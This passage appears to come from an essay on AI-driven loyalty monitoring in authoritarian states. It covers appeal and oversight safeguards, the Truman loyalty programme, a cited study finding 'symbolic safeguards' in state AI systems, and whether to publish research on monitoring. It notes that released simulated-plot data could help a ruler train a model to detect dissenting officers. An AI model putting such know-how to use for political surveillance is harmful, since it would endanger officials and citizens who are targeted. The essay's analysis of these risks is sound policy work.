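| Appeal | The accused sees the main evidence and can challenge it before an independent body | The agency that made the accusation also hears the complaint, or nobody does |
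| Outside oversight | Courts, legislators or inspectors can examine cases and error rates | Only the ruler and his staff see the results |

A programme can have some of these features and still treat people unfairly. In 1947 President Harry Truman set up a programme to remove disloyal employees from the US government. It concerned loyalty to the government, not to Truman, and employees could appeal. But Dorothy Bailey, who trained staff at the federal employment service, lost her job because of accusations from informants whose names even the board hearing her case didn't know. The Supreme Court divided evenly in 1951, which left her dismissal in place. An officer given a loyalty score by a model that nobody can explain would have similar difficulty challenging the evidence against them.

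*Researchers Detail How AI Systems Can Enable Authoritarianism* (Bernard, 2026) describes a study by Jeba Sania, Marta Ziosi and Fazl Barez of six AI systems used for policing, payments, welfare checks and war. One of the risks they looked for was "symbolic safeguards", procedures that exist without real enforcement. Bernard notes that these were more of a concern in the American and Israeli systems than in the Chinese and Russian ones. None of the six systems targeted a government's own officials or soldiers, but the researchers' conclusion that limits should be part of the software applies to loyalty monitoring too, because governments often find new uses for a system after buying it.

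Inspectors could test directly whether the system measures loyalty to the ruler by adding fictional officers to it. One might have refused an order to close parliament, and another might have criticised the president but obeyed every lawful order. If the refusal or the criticism raised an officer's risk score, the system would be protecting the ruler, whatever the law said about its purpose. Inspectors could also check whether the system covers ministers and generals who might organise a coup from above. Forethought recommends a rule that government AI should not serve partisan interests, and a test like this could help to enforce it.

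### Should researchers publish the results?

Publishing the failures of monitoring systems could weaken the fear that makes monitoring effective. *The Limits of Authoritarian AI* urges democracies and civil society groups to publicise the failures of authoritarian systems, since people often believe that AI detects more than it does. An officer who knew that a system missed most people who hid their views might be less afraid to talk to a colleague. Published error rates would also help a legislature decide whether to pay for a system, and a court decide whether to trust its results.

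But a good result would have the opposite effect. If researchers showed that software could find most plots in a simulated army, officers might stop talking even if their own government had nothing like it. A ruler could also learn from the published research which methods to buy and which errors his engineers need to fix.

The risk varies a lot between the five tests. Results on whether models help with loyalty scoring would be useful to developers and legislators, and a ruler would learn little from them that he couldn't learn by trying several models himself. The records from the plot simulation would be much more dangerous to release, because a ruler could train a model on hundreds of realistic simulated plots with the plotters labelled, which would partly make up for the shortage of real ones.

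Researchers could publish the error rates from that test and keep the messages, labels and trained software private, while letting an independent group repeat the analysis under supervision. This would make the results harder for others to check. A wealthy state could still run its own simulation, but it would have to pay for it and could never be sure that its actors plotted the way its officers would.
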